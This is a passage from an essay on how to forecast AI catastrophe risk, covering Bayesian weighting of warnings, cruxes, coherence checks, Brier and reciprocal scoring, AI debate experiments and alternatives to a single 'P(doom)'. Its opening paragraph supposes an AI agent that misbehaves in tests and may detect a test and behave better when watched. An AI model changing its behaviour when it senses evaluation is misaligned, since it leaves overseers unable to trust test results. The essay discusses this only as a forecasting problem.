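A concerned person might dismiss a test in which an agent misbehaved in 0 of 100 runs, because they think the agent detected the test, yet accept a result of 3 in 100. This can be reasonable, because detecting a test is more likely to improve an agent's behavior than to worsen it. People who consider the opposite can still treat good and bad results differently, but they have to give a reason, which is more convincing if they gave it before the test.

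The method also reduces anchoring, in which people's estimates shift toward a number they have just seen. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer reported in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000) that experts were less influenced by a number after listing arguments against it. Someone who has just read Hubinger's "greater than 10 percent" could list reasons why it might be too high or, after reading the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, reasons why it might be too low.

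### 4. Ask who would have spoken anyway

By Bayes' rule, a warning is evidence of danger only to the extent that the speaker was more likely to give it if the danger is real than if it is not. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 5 percent probability that the danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 19, and hears from one of four hypothetical sources.

| Message | Chance of hearing it if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
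|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning from a campaign group | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 7% |
| Warning from a cautious engineer | 50% | 10% | 5 | 21% |
| Reassurance from a company selling AI | 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 3.4% |
| Reassurance from a strict outside inspector | 10% | 50% | 0.2 | 1% |

The engineer's warning raises the odds to 5 to 19, a probability of 5/24, or about 21 percent. The campaign group's warning raises them only to 1.5 to 19, or about 7 percent, because the group would probably have issued one anyway. The company's reassurance is likewise weak evidence of safety.

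Silence can also be informative, and when a source nearly always sounds the alarm, its silence is more informative than its warnings. If the campaign group, which usually warns, says nothing, the likelihood ratio is 10/40, or 0.25, and the estimate falls from 5 percent to 1.3 percent. The engineer's silence has a ratio of 50/90 and lowers the estimate only to 2.8 percent.

These calculations treat each message as independent. A second engineer who reached the same conclusion from separate tests would raise the estimate from 21 to 57 percent, but the estimate should stay at 21 percent if the second engineer only trusted the first one's report.

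An experiment suggests that people discount interested sources too little. In *Persuasion Bias in Science* (2023), participants playing researchers could benefit from selecting the evidence that an evaluator saw. In theory, selective evidence should sometimes have hurt the researchers, because a wary evaluator would allow for it, but the researchers always gained. AI forecasters have a further difficulty because nobody knows the real percentages for any source. Writing down guesses at least exposes a double standard, such as assigning a ratio of 5 to every welcome expert and 1 to every unwelcome one.

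### 5. Commit to cruxes and check that the numbers agree

Forecasters can protect themselves from explaining away future evidence by stating in advance how they would respond to it. Suppose someone's estimate is 10 percent. They think a certain crux has a 20 percent chance of occurring, and that it would raise their estimate to 30 percent. Their current estimate must equal the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by their chances:

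0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × x = 10%, so x = 5%.

A forecaster might put the chance of AI catastrophe at 10 percent and expect to raise it to 30 percent if a particular warning sign appears. If the sign has a 20 percent chance of appearing, they must lower their estimate to 5 percent if it does not appear. A forecaster who would rise to 30 percent after the bad news but stay at 10 percent after the good news should already be at 14 percent. Someone who makes the opposite mistake would fall to 5 percent after the good news but explain away the bad news and stay at 10 percent, so they should already be at 6 percent.

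In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) use "coherence" to mean agreement between a model's current predictions and those it expects to make after updating. A forecaster can be coherent in this sense and still be badly wrong. Reason and colleagues find that how much incoherence harms a decision depends mainly on how accurate the predictions are.

If a crux was unlikely to occur, its failure to occur should barely change a forecaster's estimate. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the skeptical group gave about a 1 percent chance that METR or a similar body would find the dangerous abilities in question by 2030. According to Karger, such a finding would have raised their estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 1 percent. Without it, the estimate should fall only to about 0.09 percent. Skeptics with these numbers can't claim that each year without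 such a finding strongly supports their view, but they should raise their estimate tenfold if one comes.

It takes work to find good cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, turned their suggestions into 75 precise questions and had eight superforecasters rate them. One question was whether AI systems would do any of several specific things by 2030, such as freezing assets that affect at least 1 percent of a country's people for over a year. The researchers measured how much each answer would change a person's estimate of extinction risk, allowing for how likely that answer was. Questions that would be settled by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. The sample was small, and the forecasters spent less than a minute on each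 answer, but the result suggests that much public argument about AI concerns events that would change few minds.

The superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, while experts also valued questions about whether developers had aligned their systems. Each group should therefore choose some of the cruxes. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets anyone record a forecast of extinction from AI alongside forecasts for four of the most informative questions, which makes it harder to forget an inconvenient commitment.

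Forecasters can also check their probabilities for consistency. The chances that an event will and will not happen must add up to 100 percent, two wordings of the same question must get the same answer, and an event can't be more likely than a broader event that includes it. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) lists such tests for AI models, but people can use them too. In *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), models with more coherent forecasts tended to predict the stock market more accurately. That correlation among models doesn't show that making people more coherent would make them more accurate.

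### 6. Combine forecasts and score what can be scored

The average of several forecasts is usually more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, as it was in the COVID-19 surveys and the 2022 tournament. But averaging helps most when the forecasters make different mistakes. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) analyzed 241 AI models' answers to a question from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. These answers were much closer together than those of human experts. Since the models learned from much of the same text, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 241 people who investigated the question separately.

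Scores can reveal which forecasters to trust, provided they reward honesty. The most common is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counting as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 10 percent chance and reports 10 percent can expect a score of

0.1 × (0.1 − 1)² + 0.9 × (0.1 − 0)² = 0.09.

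The next table compares this with other reports the same forecaster could make, and with a rule that does not square the difference.

| Reported chance | Expected Brier score | Expected score without squaring |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10% (the true belief) | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 30% | 0.13 | 0.34 |

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. It squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the difference were not squared, a forecaster who thought an AI catastrophe less than 50% likely would do best on average by reporting a probability of zero.

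Forecasters can also improve their Brier scores by making their probabilities coherent. Suppose someone gives a 10 percent chance that an event will happen and a 95 percent chance that it won't. Changing these to 7.5 and 92.5 percent lowers the combined score of the two forecasts from 0.0125 to 0.01125 if the event does not happen, and from 1.7125 to 1.71125 if it does. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* gives a general method for making such corrections, which improve the score however the events turn out.

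Forecasts of extinction by 2100 cannot be scored in time to help correct either dismissal or alarm. The incentive is also skewed, because organizers can pay out only if humanity survives, in which case a forecast of zero scores best. A forecaster who cared only about the prize would therefore report zero even if they privately expected disaster. Honest scoring is possible for shorter-term questions, but in the 2022 tournament overall accuracy on those did not favor either camp.

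### Scoring forecasters against each other

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a way to score forecasts on questions that nobody can settle in time. Organizers divide good forecasters into separate teams and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to try to forecast accurately, their best strategy is to do the same.

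One study tested the idea behind reciprocal scoring on ten questions whose answers would be known within a month, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. About 1,300 people were randomly assigned to three groups. One group competed for prizes for the best Brier scores, another competed to match a panel of superforecasters, and the third made forecasts that nobody would score. On the main measure, the two competing groups were about equally accurate and both beat the unscored group. On a second measure, which accounted for people's whole range of forecasts, the panel-matching group did slightly worse than the Brier group. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that this was not quite reciprocal scoring, since the participants were predicting a separate panel, and calls for tests in other settings.

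In August 2020, Karger and colleagues had two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predict how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order (a correlation of 0.83), but their forecast of total deaths that year was too low. Their combined median was 280,000, and the country reported almost 379,000.

The method can also reward conformity. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize if they all name the same number of future pandemic deaths. They could all do serious research and say 500 million, or do none and say zero, and in either case none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. Including someone whom the others know to be diligent can fix this, because they then have to do serious research to match that person's answer.

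Even a diligent forecaster has a reason to hide an unpopular opinion, however. If she puts the risk from AI at 20 percent but expects the other team's median to be 2 percent, she will earn more by reporting something near 2. A skeptic among concerned experts would be similarly tempted to report a higher number. Large teams reduce the problem for obscure facts, because if 50 people each have a 10 percent chance of finding one, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5 percent. But team size helps little when everyone has the same facts and judges them differently. In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 exercise, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though usually not very different.

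Organizers could ask everyone for their own estimate and a prediction of the other team's, and pay only for the second. The gap between the two would show where people expect to be in a minority, but not who is right, because someone who predicts colleagues well may still predict AI poorly.

### What training, teams and AI debaters achieved

The best evidence that people can learn to forecast comes from tournaments that an American intelligence agency funded from 2011 to 2015. In 2014, Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported on the first two years of the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead. The project trained people to use reference classes and average several estimates. It also formed teams whose members could share information and question each other's reasons, and it put the top 2 percent of first-year forecasters into elite teams. All three measures improved accuracy,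 although part of the elite teams' advantage came from selecting people who had already done well. In 2016, Welton Chang and colleagues reported that training of less than an hour had improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent over the four years.

That is a good improvement for an hour of training, but it would not close the gap between the AI camps. A 10 percent improvement would, for example, lower untrained people's average Brier score from 0.20 to 0.18. The questions were also mostly about geopolitics and had answers within about a year, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes.

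AI systems might help people consider the opposite by arguing both sides. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tested this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) with 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. The participants judged whether factual claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, two copies of an AI model argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In others, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong about half the time.

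| Share of correct judgments | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, mainstream participants | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Debate, skeptical participants | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Single adviser, mainstream participants | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Single adviser, skeptical participants | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate helped mainstream and skeptical participants about equally. The single adviser made the mainstream group less accurate, and when it argued against a correct answer, participants abandoned that answer about half the time. This comparison puts advisers at a disadvantage, since a reliable one would argue for the wrong answer less often. Among skeptical participants, the advantage of debate over the adviser was not statistically significant.

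Participants remained overconfident even after a debate. Their Brier score was 0.231, compared with 0.335 with a single adviser, but that is only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering "50 percent" every time. Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges, so those results give no direct evidence about people. Experts had checked the answer to every claim in the study. In a debate about AI catastrophe, nobody could check whether the more persuasive side was right, and the debaters would be AI systems made by companies with an interest in the answer.

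### Whether one number is enough

Some critics would object to asking for a single probability at all. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that it hides the difference between randomness and ignorance. He imagines a six-sided die of which we have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. Three different answers are then reasonable:

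- Belief, the strength of the evidence for a star, is 1/6, because we know of one starred side.
- Plausibility, what remains after subtracting the evidence against a star, is 4/6, because only two sides are certainly blank.
- Probability could be 1/3, because one of the three sides we have seen has a star.

Lohn proposes that experts divide 100 percent among certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Lohn then calculates the probability of catastrophe from the first two numbers alone. Someone who answers 25, 75 and 0 therefore has a probability of 25 percent, and so does someone who answers 0.1, 0.3 and 99.6 (0.1 is a quarter of 0.4), even though the first person thinks they know the odds and the second admits to knowing almost nothing. By the same arithmetic, the skeptical and concerned groups in the adversarial collaboration could have been equally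 certain that a catastrophe will happen and differed only in how they divided the rest between certainty that it won't and ignorance.

This improves clarity, but it gives a motivated reasoner more numbers to choose from. Using the answers of the person who gave 0.1, 0.3 and 99.6, a campaigner could accurately report that catastrophe is 99.7 percent plausible, and a lobbyist could just as accurately report that belief in it is only 0.1 percent.

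The numbers are also hard to combine. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15 and 20 percent certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85 and 80 percent represent ignorance, their combined belief in catastrophe is 32 percent. If they represent certainty that no catastrophe will happen, it is 3 or 4 percent, depending on the rule used to combine them. Lohn acknowledges that these rules can give strange and varied results and that his measures may be no more accurate than probabilities. He wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and against it. A forecaster can easily answer those two questions in the first step and still give a probability, which anyone comparing the costs and benefits of a safety program will need.

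### Correcting without feedback, and correcting too far

Habits that improve forecasts about elections may not improve forecasts about extinction. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists checking estimates against real outcomes as a key unsolved problem. In *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, Josh Rosenberg, who co-wrote the tournament studies, also mentions that it is difficult to identify accurate forecasters on AI.

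Karger's partial answer is to practice on rare events with known rates, such as deaths from lightning, and find out which ways of asking produce the most accurate estimates. This could correct a general difficulty with small numbers, but it wouldn't show whether someone has judged the behavior of future AI systems correctly. It might even mislead forecasters if practice on rare events taught them to assume that AI catastrophe is rare too. Defining the outcome, making the numbers coherent and committing to cruxes depend least on feedback, because a forecaster can check these steps for mistakes today.

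People who suspect a bias may also overcorrect. Psychologists have seen this in experiments on first impressions. People who had thought about a trait during one task tended to see it in a stranger they judged afterward, but when experimenters reminded them of the earlier task, their judgments shifted the other way.

Suppose a forecaster who is worried about AI puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, and suspects that dread has doubled her odds. She halves them to 1 to 18, or 5.3 percent. If she was wrong about the dread, she has added an error to a sound estimate. If she had instead been avoiding a frightening conclusion, and an unbiased estimate would have been 18 percent, she has moved further from it. A reader who thinks all such forecasters are alarmists may then halve the odds again, to 2.7 percent, without knowing she has already corrected them. A skeptic who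 raises an estimate to make up for suspected denial runs the same risks in reverse.

Repairing the reasoning is safer than adjusting the final estimate. A forecaster who thinks dread made her accept a weak study should reassess the study and assign it a new likelihood ratio. Her estimate may then fall, stay the same, or rise if the study turns out to be stronger than she thought. Adjusting the estimate directly makes sense only where a record of scored forecasts shows the size and direction of the error. Forecasters who have repeatedly underestimated AI progress have such a record and can raise their next forecast of it accordingly, but nobody has a comparable record for extinction.
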